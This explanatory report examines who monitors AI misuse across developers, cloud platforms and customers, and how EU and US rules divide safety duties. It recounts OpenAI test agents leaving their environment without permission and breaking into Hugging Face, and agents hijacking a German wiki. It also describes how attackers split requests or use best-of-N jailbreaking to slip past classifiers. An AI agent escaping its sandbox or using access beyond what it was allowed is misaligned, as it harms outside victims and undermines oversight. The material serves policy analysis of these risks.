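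Users of open models can also make up for some of the gap in ability. Goemans and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small open-weight Qwen model performed about as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, after researchers gave it more computing power for each answer.

When access is resold, the developer receives the requests, but they come from the reseller's accounts and don't identify the actual users. Anthropic describes proxy services that buy access through networks of fraudulent accounts and resell it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. This makes account history weaker evidence, because one account's record may combine the requests of many strangers. Suspending an account also achieves little, because the network replaces it. Only the reseller knows who its customers are, and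 it has no reason to identify them.

The victims can still see the attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC considers the activity noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warns that this could change if later tools prioritize stealth more. The agency also found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, which ordinary security practice would mostly have prevented. Neither Johnson nor Martin reports how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access, so the relative size of the two blind spots is unclear.

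### OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026

The intrusion at Hugging Face shows that a victim may learn little about the model behind an attack. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills. They left the test environment without permission and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The table tracks what each company knew, based mainly on the companies' own accounts.

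| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
| 5–7 July | | A second alert leads staff to a compromised internal system. They take it offline, make repairs and resume testing. |
| 11–13 July | The agents break in. | Nobody connects the tests with Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | It announces an intrusion by an AI agent and doesn't know which model was behind it. | |
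| 17 July | OpenAI contacts it as a customer. | It asks whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | | A new alert reveals unusual activity, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | It confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found. | It finds Hugging Face credentials during its investigation, gets in touch and makes the connection. |
| 21 July | | It discloses the incident publicly. |

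Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the attacker had touched. But it couldn't tell whether the model was a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Its co-founder Clement Delangue later said the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*), a suspicion that was correct but did not identify OpenAI.

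OpenAI held the other half of the evidence but was slow to recognise it. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement. CTech describes this as at least a week after the first signs of trouble. OpenAI's technical report dates the realisation to 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. The link became clear when the companies compared their findings. The credentials matched, and Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

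In late May, an OpenAI team had already noticed an agent getting internet access it was not supposed to have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights such signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI also reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication with one another in early July.

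OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity. It had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the tests to measure what the models could do without them. In preliminary experiments after the incident, a second model that reviews an agent's actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in every case OpenAI tried. OpenAI also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

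These claims are plausible, but OpenAI tested the safeguards on an incident it already understood, which doesn't show how many false alarms the same settings would cause in everyday use. The history also suggests that better detection would not have been enough, because staff investigated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and let the testing continue or resume. The failure came at the review step, which OpenAI has since changed as well. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

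During these tests, OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer. No customer or cloud platform was responsible for monitoring the agents, so when OpenAI's own review failed, the victim was the next party to notice.

### Identity checks by cloud providers

Banks have to check who their customers are, a practice called "know your customer". Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government require the same of cloud providers that supply computing power for advanced AI development. Extending the checks to everyday use of finished models would be harder, because a large training run belongs to one identifiable customer and lasts for weeks, while requests to a finished model arrive in huge numbers and often come from other programs.

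An identity check makes the other steps more effective, though it doesn't detect misuse itself. A network of 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 convincing identities, and a service could recognise a banned customer who returned. Honest users could benefit too. If a security company had proved its identity and explained its work, the service could clear false alarms about it quickly and perhaps block fewer of its requests.

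The check covers the person who opens the account, who may not be the person who uses it. A reseller can pass with a false or borrowed identity and then let anyone use the account. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited the routes meant for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, and it has strengthened verification for those routes. Criminals also resell access obtained through genuine promotional offers, according to an item listed in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). Someone who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't need a cloud account.

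The main objection is privacy. Goemans and colleagues note that critics have called identity checks by cloud providers incompatible with other rules, such as privacy law. Ansari adds that the conflict is sharper for using models than for training them, because monitoring each request reveals what individual people ask. In the example of 10 million requests, the service would have to store all of them to find 100 harmful ones, and its reviewers would read about 10,000 harmless ones. If these came from the clinic's chatbot, the reviewers would read patients' descriptions of their symptoms, and an identity check could attach a name to each one.

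Goemans and colleagues suggest a compromise for platforms that host models. An automated system would screen a limited group of users, and would keep and open particular logs only when a very precise test indicated a specific kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. The base-rate example shows how precise that test would have to be. For customers who rent computers to run their own models, the platform might need better confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data even from the machine's owner. Even then, Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

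## Moving misuse monitoring between developer, cloud and customer

Many businesses with confidential material use hosted models under zero data retention, which means the provider deletes prompts and outputs as soon as it has processed them. A clinic might insist on this so that no outsider stores its patients' questions. The provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but it can't compare requests later, so it may miss a harmful project that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces.

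In 2026 Anthropic and Amazon repeatedly changed how they handled this trade-off for the Claude Fable model family. In less than six months, the records that monitoring depends on moved from the developer to the cloud platform, and then, for some businesses, to the customer.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Amazon Bedrock offers models from several developers through Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS). With earlier Claude models, prompts and outputs stayed inside AWS and Anthropic never saw them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. Bedrock passed customers' legal and security reviews on that promise, because a bank that already trusted Amazon with its data didn't have to trust another company.

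Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' retention for these models on every platform that offers them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Bedrock customers also had to choose the provider_data_share setting, which let Amazon pass their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. AWS warned in its launch post that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

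Anthropic's main reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times, hoping the model will comply with one version. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless one request at a time.

In September Anthropic added stolen credentials to its reasons. A thief who has a company's access key can send requests that look like the company's own, and a change in the pattern of use may be the only sign of the theft. That month an Anthropic threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

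These examples are good reasons for keeping some records, but they don't show how long to keep them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular.

Under its older zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it could count the alarms on each account without storing any conversation. But its software couldn't reconstruct a project from parts that raised no alarm, and a reviewer couldn't reread a conversation to check whether an alarm was false.

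### Objections from customers

Chris Farris of the security research firm Securosis argued that Amazon had given up what made Bedrock valuable, its neutral position between companies and model developers. Anthropic became a sub-processor, another company with access to the customer's data. A regulated business would have to amend its data agreements, update its list of sub-processors and review its legal basis for each use of the model.

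The new rule was a problem for health organisations because US law requires them to have a contract, called a business associate agreement, with any company that handles patients' data on their behalf. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had such an agreement with Amazon and asked whether Anthropic would offer one for Bedrock. A German commenter called the rule "a deal breaker".

Farris also worried that the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data held by American companies, would now reach European customers' prompts. Because Amazon is also an American company, involving Anthropic mattered less than the creation of records that authorities could demand.

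Other complaints were about the launch itself. Amazon gave security teams no warning. Anyone with the right access key could turn on sharing for a whole account with one command, which appeared in a different log from most Bedrock activity. Amazon had designed a policy that blocks the setting across an organisation, but hadn't published the instructions when the model launched.

The two companies also described the arrangement differently. Amazon said the data would leave its boundary, while Anthropic said on its support page that data retained for Bedrock customers stayed in AWS. Farris suggested that both could be true if Anthropic's software and reviewers read the records on Amazon's computers. Neither account shows how much Bedrock traffic Anthropic read.

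Three days into the arrangement, Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw Fable 5 from all users, citing a US export control directive. The model was back by early July, and a developer writing for Classmethod, a Japanese IT company, still had to choose provider_data_share to use it.

### Amazon takes over the review

By September Amazon had introduced a setting called aws_review, which IT Brief Australia described as new when Claude Fable 5.1 came out. Amazon now keeps the traffic for up to 30 days, runs automated detection on it and may have its own staff review it, but doesn't pass the content to Anthropic.

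AWS's *Data retention* ranks the settings from least to most permissive:

| Setting | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| none | Nobody stores prompts or outputs |
| default | The model's own policy applies, and Amazon may store data for safety purposes |
| aws_review | Amazon may store the data and have its staff review it |
| provider_data_share | Originally, sharing with the developer; now the same as aws_review |

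Every model has a minimum setting, and Bedrock blocks requests from customers below it. A customer can choose a setting for a single project or for its whole account in one region. The rule is

effective setting = first choice made, in the order project, account, model default.

A clinic could therefore set its account to "none" and one project to aws_review, and use Fable 5.2 only in that project. If the clinic also used Claude Opus 4.8 there, Amazon would store none of the Opus traffic, because the setting only permits retention and Opus 4.8 doesn't require it.

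AWS's documents differ on what its staff may read. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions human review only for traffic that a classifier has flagged, but AWS states elsewhere that it may review any request to these models. A customer with privileged or medical records needs AWS to confirm in writing which applies.

### Keeping only flagged traffic

For the hosted OpenAI models on Bedrock, Amazon keeps only requests that a classifier flags, again for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask Amazon to keep nothing. If the classifier flags one harmless request in a thousand, as in the earlier example of a large service, Amazon keeps no record of about 99.9% of harmless requests.

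The drawback is that software can link only what the classifier already suspected. Suppose someone splits a harmful project into 20 requests that look harmless, so that each has a one in a thousand chance of an alarm. The chance that Amazon keeps at least two of them is about

(20 × 19 / 2) × 0.001² ≈ 0.0002,

or one in 5,000. If the pieces were suspicious enough for the classifier to flag half of them, Amazon would keep about ten, and flagged records would work almost as well as complete ones. Which policy is better therefore depends on how well attackers can disguise single requests, and Amazon's description gives no figures for this.

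### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft also begins with flagged content. In its Azure OpenAI Service, classifiers score prompts and outputs for harm, and other software looks for patterns such as repeated jailbreak attempts. As Microsoft described the process in November 2025, an AI model usually reviews the flagged samples, and authorised employees review them when the model isn't confident enough. A manager has to approve their access. Microsoft emails a customer whose abuse it has confirmed, normally gives it a chance to explain or fix the problem, and can suspend the account.

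Microsoft lets customers with very sensitive data apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which removes human review. The company warns that detection may then be less accurate, but doesn't say by how much. It still notifies these customers of suspected abuse and expects them to respond.

The party that monitors Claude depends on how the customer buys it, even within one cloud. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists who handles the data on each route:

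| Route to Claude | Who handles the data |
|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon |
| Google Cloud, version managed by Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, version managed by Google | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic |

Two companies could both use Claude through Google and be monitored by different parties. Someone who spread requests across Bedrock, Google's version and Anthropic's own service would split the record among three companies. The 30-day rule for Fable applies on all these routes, and the main way around it is an arrangement Anthropic announced in September.

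### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* introduced a system that stores the records with the customer. Anthropic consulted more than 100 businesses, including large US banks. Many accepted the case for monitoring, but their rules restrict who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. They wanted their own staff to review it.

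Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) works in four steps:

1. The service sends a copy of each prompt and output to the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer's key encrypts it. Anthropic and the cloud platform keep no copy after the transfer.
2. Detection software reads a rolling window of these records. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for stolen credentials and for agents that exceed their instructions.
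3. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or outputs.
4. The customer's security team collects the alert, opens its own records and decides what to do.

Anthropic runs misuse detection for customers who buy from it directly. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs it, and all the data stays in that provider's environment. According to Pogorelec, neither provider's staff can read the conversations.

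This works well for stolen keys. An outside reviewer who sees unusual requests from a bank's account has to ask the bank whether they are genuine, while the bank's own team can check with the employee whose key was used. But the team has to be large enough to handle the alerts. Help Net Security also reports that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the rolling window, so a customer can't tell how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to avoid detection.

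EFS wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. Three months earlier, it had said that safe use of such models required retention. Anthropic said the waiver was meant to smooth the transition. It may also have judged these customers to be low-risk. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, so it also had a commercial reason to keep them. While the waiver lasts, nobody outside the customer has stored conversations to search for patterns.

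### The position in December 2026

Anthropic began rolling out Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 23 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Customers who use EFS keep their prompts and outputs on their own servers for 30 days. EFS was still in public beta, and support for Microsoft Foundry was yet to come.

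The same rules apply to Claude Fable 5.2 as to its predecessors. As of early December, Anthropic required 30-day retention for it unless an eligible organisation used EFS or Anthropic expressly authorised an exception. Using the model on Bedrock requires aws_review.

The October version of AWS's *Data retention* referred customers who wanted zero retention on Bedrock to Anthropic. By late November, Amazon was granting zero retention to customers eligible for EFS and telling them to request it from AWS.

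The waiver's end date is less clear. In October Amazon said that zero retention for eligible customers on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would last until 31 December 2026, after which it would keep all their traffic to those models for up to 30 days. Its November page on retention gives no date for any model. A business that relies on the waiver should get the January terms from AWS before the end of the year.

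### Comparing the three arrangements

The companies have documented where the records go and who may read them, but they have said much less about what their software compares. The table marks entries inferred from the design.

| | Sharing with Anthropic (June) | Review by Amazon (September) | EFS (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic that software could link | All Bedrock customers, and Anthropic's direct customers (inferred) | All Bedrock customers, but no traffic from other routes (inferred) | One customer's sessions and accounts; links between customers are undocumented |
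| Outsiders who may read conversations | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers | Amazon staff | None |
| Who pays | Anthropic, for storage and review (inferred) | Amazon, for storage and review (inferred) | The customer, for storage and its own reviewers |
| Who could notice an abusive customer | Anthropic | Amazon | The detection software, whose alerts go to the customer |

Linking different customers' accounts matters when an attacker spreads requests over several companies' accounts, for example by using keys stolen from 20 companies. Anthropic found the distillation campaigns of February 2026 by linking accounts. It is unclear whether EFS can still link accounts across customers, because Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement what information leaves each customer's storage.

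Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storing and moving the data. Storage probably costs them less than having analysts review every alert, since a million exchanges of 20 kilobytes each take up only 20 gigabytes.

The companies' descriptions give no detection or false alarm rates, so there is no evidence yet that any of the three arrangements catches more misuse than the others. A customer can easily verify that the retention rule exists, because the service rejects the customer's requests until the customer complies. But that doesn't show that anyone finds misuse in the stored records.

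EFS may make this easier to test, because the alerts go to the customer. With Anthropic's agreement, a bank could stage 20 harmless imitations of an attack and count how many produced Safety Cases. If 14 did, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. Several banks could pool their results to get a more precise estimate. They could also report what share of the alerts from their ordinary use were false. Under the other two arrangements, a customer might learn of an alarm only when the provider contacted it or suspended its account.

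### When the customer is the abuser

EFS is weakest when the customer itself is misusing the model. An honest security team can investigate a single employee, but if the company's leaders are responsible, the alert goes to them. They also control the storage and the encryption key, so they might be able to delete records or cut off access to them. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether the service would stop if they did.

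Some protection remains, because the service still screens each request as it arrives and only eligible organisations can use EFS, so a criminal group would first have to pass as one. Anthropic may also keep classifier results, as it does under its older zero-retention agreements, but its announcement mentions no signal that would alert its own staff to a Safety Case.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed a different approach, called Private Safety Processing. As with EFS, software looks for patterns across records that the customer controls, and the customer receives the full alert. But OpenAI also learns the alert's category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act against the account, so an abusive company couldn't simply ignore the warning.

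OpenAI was then testing the system with early customers and had not published the technical details. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders couldn't yet check OpenAI's claim that it can find such patterns without its staff reading any content. The design also makes mistakes harder to correct. An innocent customer that disputes an alert may have to show OpenAI confidential work to clear its name. Because customers choose which records to show, a guilty one can withhold incriminating conversations.

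## What rules and proposals ask of each layer

Companies can reassign misuse monitoring by changing a contract, as Anthropic and Amazon did. Governments and standards bodies also divide safety work among the layers, and some of their rules carry fines. A rule that assigns a safety check to a company works only if the company can do the check and someone else can tell whether it did.

### Voluntary guidance

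The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) covers deliberate misuse that threatens public safety, such as weapons development and cyberattacks. It mainly addresses the base-model trainer, who knows the model's design best and can reduce risks before anyone builds on it. The trainer should identify misuse risks, plan for them, protect the weights, measure and reduce the risks, monitor misuse, and disclose these practices.

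The January 2025 text is a second draft for public comment. Later that month President Trump revoked an executive order that the draft cites as part of its basis, and in June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies can still use the draft's voluntary guidelines as a checklist, but the draft gives no agency the power to penalise those that ignore them.

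The draft gives the other layers smaller roles:

- Cloud platforms protect the weights stored on their computers.
- Model repositories and app stores set terms of use and look for evidence of misuse.
- Fine-tuners and deployers start from the developer's information and manage the risks of their own product.
- Outside evaluators test models and help to set standards for audits.

Cloud platforms are well suited to their role because they control the computers, even when they can't read customers' requests. Repositories are in a weaker position because neither they nor the trainer can monitor a model after people download it.

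Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and research groups, published guidance for open-weight models in 2024. The guidance, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, describes 15 measures that came out of a workshop held with the code-sharing platform GitHub. Ten aim to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it.

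Proposals for curbing nonconsensual sexual images show how the layers could work together. The trainer would screen its training data, and both the trainer and the fine-tuner would add filters. The repository would remove models made to produce such images, the app's developer would add detection and a way for users to report images, and social networks would limit their spread. An outsider can test most of these steps, such as the filters and the reporting button, but usually has only the trainer's word that the training data was screened.

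Srikumar and colleagues also warn that some duties can end up with no company responsible for them, and that licences forbidding harmful uses may have little effect because they are hard to enforce. Their table of measures has columns for trainers, fine-tuners, repositories and app developers, but none for dataset builders. The American draft's list of supply-chain roles also omits dataset builders, although they are best placed to check training data.

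### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act is binding. Under the Act, a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under its own name is the model's "provider". Providers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

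The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, as a rough test of which models count as general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

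Every developer must have a policy for complying with copyright law. The table lists the other main duties and what those who receive the evidence could check.

| Duty | Who receives the evidence | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The Commission's AI Office, on request | A good deal, if it also gets access to the model and the training records |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | The model's behaviour, but not its training data |
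| Public summary of the training content | Everyone | Very little without the data |
| Risk assessments, tests, security and incident reports (systemic-risk models only) | The AI Office | Test results, if it can repeat the tests; incidents mostly through the developer's logs |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model's developer must tell companies that build on the model where its training data came from and how it selected the data. A fine-tuner therefore gets a better attestation than most receive today, but still has to rely on the developer's word. In November 2026, civil society groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

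Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties in the table, unless their model poses systemic risk. The Act's reasoning is that publishing the weights and design details already makes a model transparent. The European Commission accepts that open weights don't reveal the training data, so these developers must still publish the summary and have a copyright policy. As a result, the developer of a smaller open model may owe no documentation to a company that downloads it, even though that company can run more tests than a customer of a hosted model.

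The duties for general-purpose models fall on whoever puts the model on the market. A dataset builder that trains no models has none of these duties, but ordinary law on copyright and illegal images still applies to it.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether

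computation for the modification > ⅓ × computation for the original model.

If a fine-tuner can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, its threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. A fine-tuner that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the fine-tuner takes on the extra duties for such models.

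Composer 2 appears to be well over the threshold, since Cursor says its own training used about three times as much computation as the training of the Kimi base model.

Very few companies do that much training. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens, while a third of the original training would have been about 183 billion, roughly 600 times as many. Cao and colleagues weakened refusal with 1,600 harmless examples. The amount of computation is therefore a poor guide to whether fine-tuning has damaged a safeguard. The Commission chose it partly because companies can estimate it easily, but concedes that few modifications may currently meet the test, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

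The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The developer can partly do this by fine-tuning its own model on typical datasets before release and measuring the damage, but it can't test customer weights it has never seen.

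The EU AI Act's wording leaves open whether a company that modifies AI becomes a provider. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes companies that struggle to work this out.

A company can also become a provider without training a model. Suppose a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly forbids its use in the EU. If a second company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. That company would then have to publish a summary of the model's training data, which it has probably never seen.

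### Nudification apps and postponed duties

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Compliance is easier to check than for most rules in the AI Act, because regulators can test an app with computer-generated pictures. A single forbidden image proves that the app fails, but repeated refusals are weaker evidence that it complies. App stores can remove an offending app, but no intermediary can stop someone from making these images at home with an open-weight model.

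The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and some that form part of regulated products.

The delay affects companies near the end of the supply chain most. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, a duty that the European Commission had expected to begin in August 2026. Some deployers will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The law firm CMS notes that the Act also sets quality standards for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems. A fine-tuner could check its own data against those standards, but not the data used to train a base model it downloaded.

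### Incidents before release

Developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Legal analysts disagree about whether this requirement covers incidents during tests of unreleased models, such as the July 2026 tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the incident probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting duty. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty applies to companies whose models are already on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

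*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) predates the incident and draws a different line. On this reading, the Act arguably applies once a developer puts a model to work inside the company, unless the model is built and used solely for scientific research. Testing before that point arguably remains outside the Act. Whether the Act applied in July would then depend on whether OpenAI was already using the same models for its own work.

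Both sides can find support in the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, and call on developers to assess systemic risk throughout the model's life. But they also quote the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research or development before release.

OpenAI's practice hasn't settled the matter. According to Herbosch, it told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. It also filed a report after agents took over a German wiki, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has explained which obligation that report was meant to meet. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.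 There is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without causing measurable harm.

OpenAI filed no formal report in a third case, known as RubyGems, the Commission confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission asked the companies for more details, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed since.

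American state laws have a similar gap. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share one definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the July incident met all of these conditions. They object that investigators often need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive, so the law shouldn't make deception a condition for reporting.

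Even a clear duty to report would leave regulators dependent on the developer's account, because the developer holds the logs. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in ordinary service. An independent investigator of AI incidents with similar powers could compare the developer's logs with the victim's.

### California's training-data law

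Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in the state to post a summary of its training data. The summary covers where the datasets came from, how large they are, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data.

Unlike the EU's one-third rule, the law counts a company as a developer if its fine-tuning materially changes how the system works or performs, however little computation it used. This assigns the duty well, since the fine-tuner knows what data it added. The law covers the data that the developer itself used, so it is less clear whether a fine-tuner must also describe the base model's data. If it must, it can only repeat what the base model's trainer has published.

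Readers of a training data summary can see what it discloses, such as the use of personal data, but they need access to the data or a signed training log to detect an omission. The law doesn't require an audit, a bill of materials or proof that the listed datasets are the ones used to train the model.

### Where the duties should lie

One school of thought puts most duties on the base-model trainer. The trainer controls the pretraining data, has the most skilled staff, and can fix a problem once for every product built on the model. Some safeguards are also available only to the trainer. For example, a deployer can't filter text that a model has already learned. And if someone downloads the weights for private use, there may be no deployer to regulate.

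The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against this view in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. Whether an output is harmful often depends on context that the model lacks, such as whether a marketer or a fraudster asked for a persuasive email. They would therefore put more of the defence where attacks arrive, such as in email filters. The U.S. AI Safety Institute agrees that misuse risk depends partly on attackers' resources and society's defences, though it gives developers the largest role.

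The context argument is strong for ordinary requests but weaker for rare, dangerous knowledge. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that a trainer can durably keep some facts out of a model, and the absence of those facts is a property of the model. Deployers also can't take over every upstream duty. A clinic, for example, has neither the training data nor the specialists to test a model for knowledge of weapons.

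A third approach assigns each duty separately, based on who controls the relevant step, who could foresee the harm, who benefits, and who has the skill and money to prevent it. When a model stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, all four criteria point to the fine-tuner. The fine-tuner controls the training, can foresee the risk from published studies, sells the result, and has the technical skill to run a test.

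Misuse monitoring is harder to assign. If a clinic runs a chatbot on downloaded weights, the clinic controls the logs and benefits from the product, but may have nobody who can analyse the logs. Someone has to decide whether control and benefit matter more than expertise. One solution leaves the duty with the clinic and requires the software supplier to provide the tools and training. Under this approach, companies may not know in advance what their duties are, and each can argue that another was better placed to monitor. A fixed list of duties is cruder but easier to enforce.

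### Strict liability and its critics

Lawmakers can also let companies choose their own precautions but make them pay for the harm they cause. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the company was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed it for advanced AI, along with compulsory insurance and extra damages in cases that came close to catastrophe. The extra damages would give companies a reason to prevent disasters that would destroy them and leave them unable to pay compensation.

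This partly avoids the verification problem. A court doesn't have to decide whether the trainer's data filter was good enough, and the trainer, who knows most about the filter, has a reason to improve it. But the victim still has to show which product caused the harm, which Hugging Face couldn't do from its own logs after the July break-in.

Critics also object that strict liability could make a developer pay for modifications it can't see or prevent. Developers might then stop releasing weights, which would hurt the researchers who depend on them. Supporters can reply that the developer should bear the cost because a release can't be undone. Both arguments have merit, and which is stronger depends on how much additional harm open models cause.

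The EU is about to introduce a milder version in its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim needn't prove carelessness but normally has to show a defect. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume one. A company that substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer. Free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. This gives the company a financial reason to test a component that came with no guarantee.

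### A model of who invests in safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) uses game theory to study how much companies would spend on safety without such rules. In the game, one developer sells several competing firms access to a model. The developer first chooses how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers.

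Only the firms bear the cost of accidents in the main version, such as damage to their reputation. Each firm's cost of producing one unit is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the number of safety examples that the developer trains on and k is the number that the firm adds. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and reflects the fact that the developer's general examples are less useful to a firm than its own. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, while b is the penalty for imperfect safety and β is how quickly more data reduces it.

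Each firm has a target for k + n^ρ, where n is the number of examples the developer trains on and k is the amount the firm adds to reach the target. Suppose the target is 1,000 and ρ is 0.5. If the developer trains on 10,000 examples, those contribute √10,000 = 100, and the firm adds the other 900. The developer would have to train on a million examples before the firm added nothing. Firms therefore add less when the developer does more, but the combined level of safety never falls.

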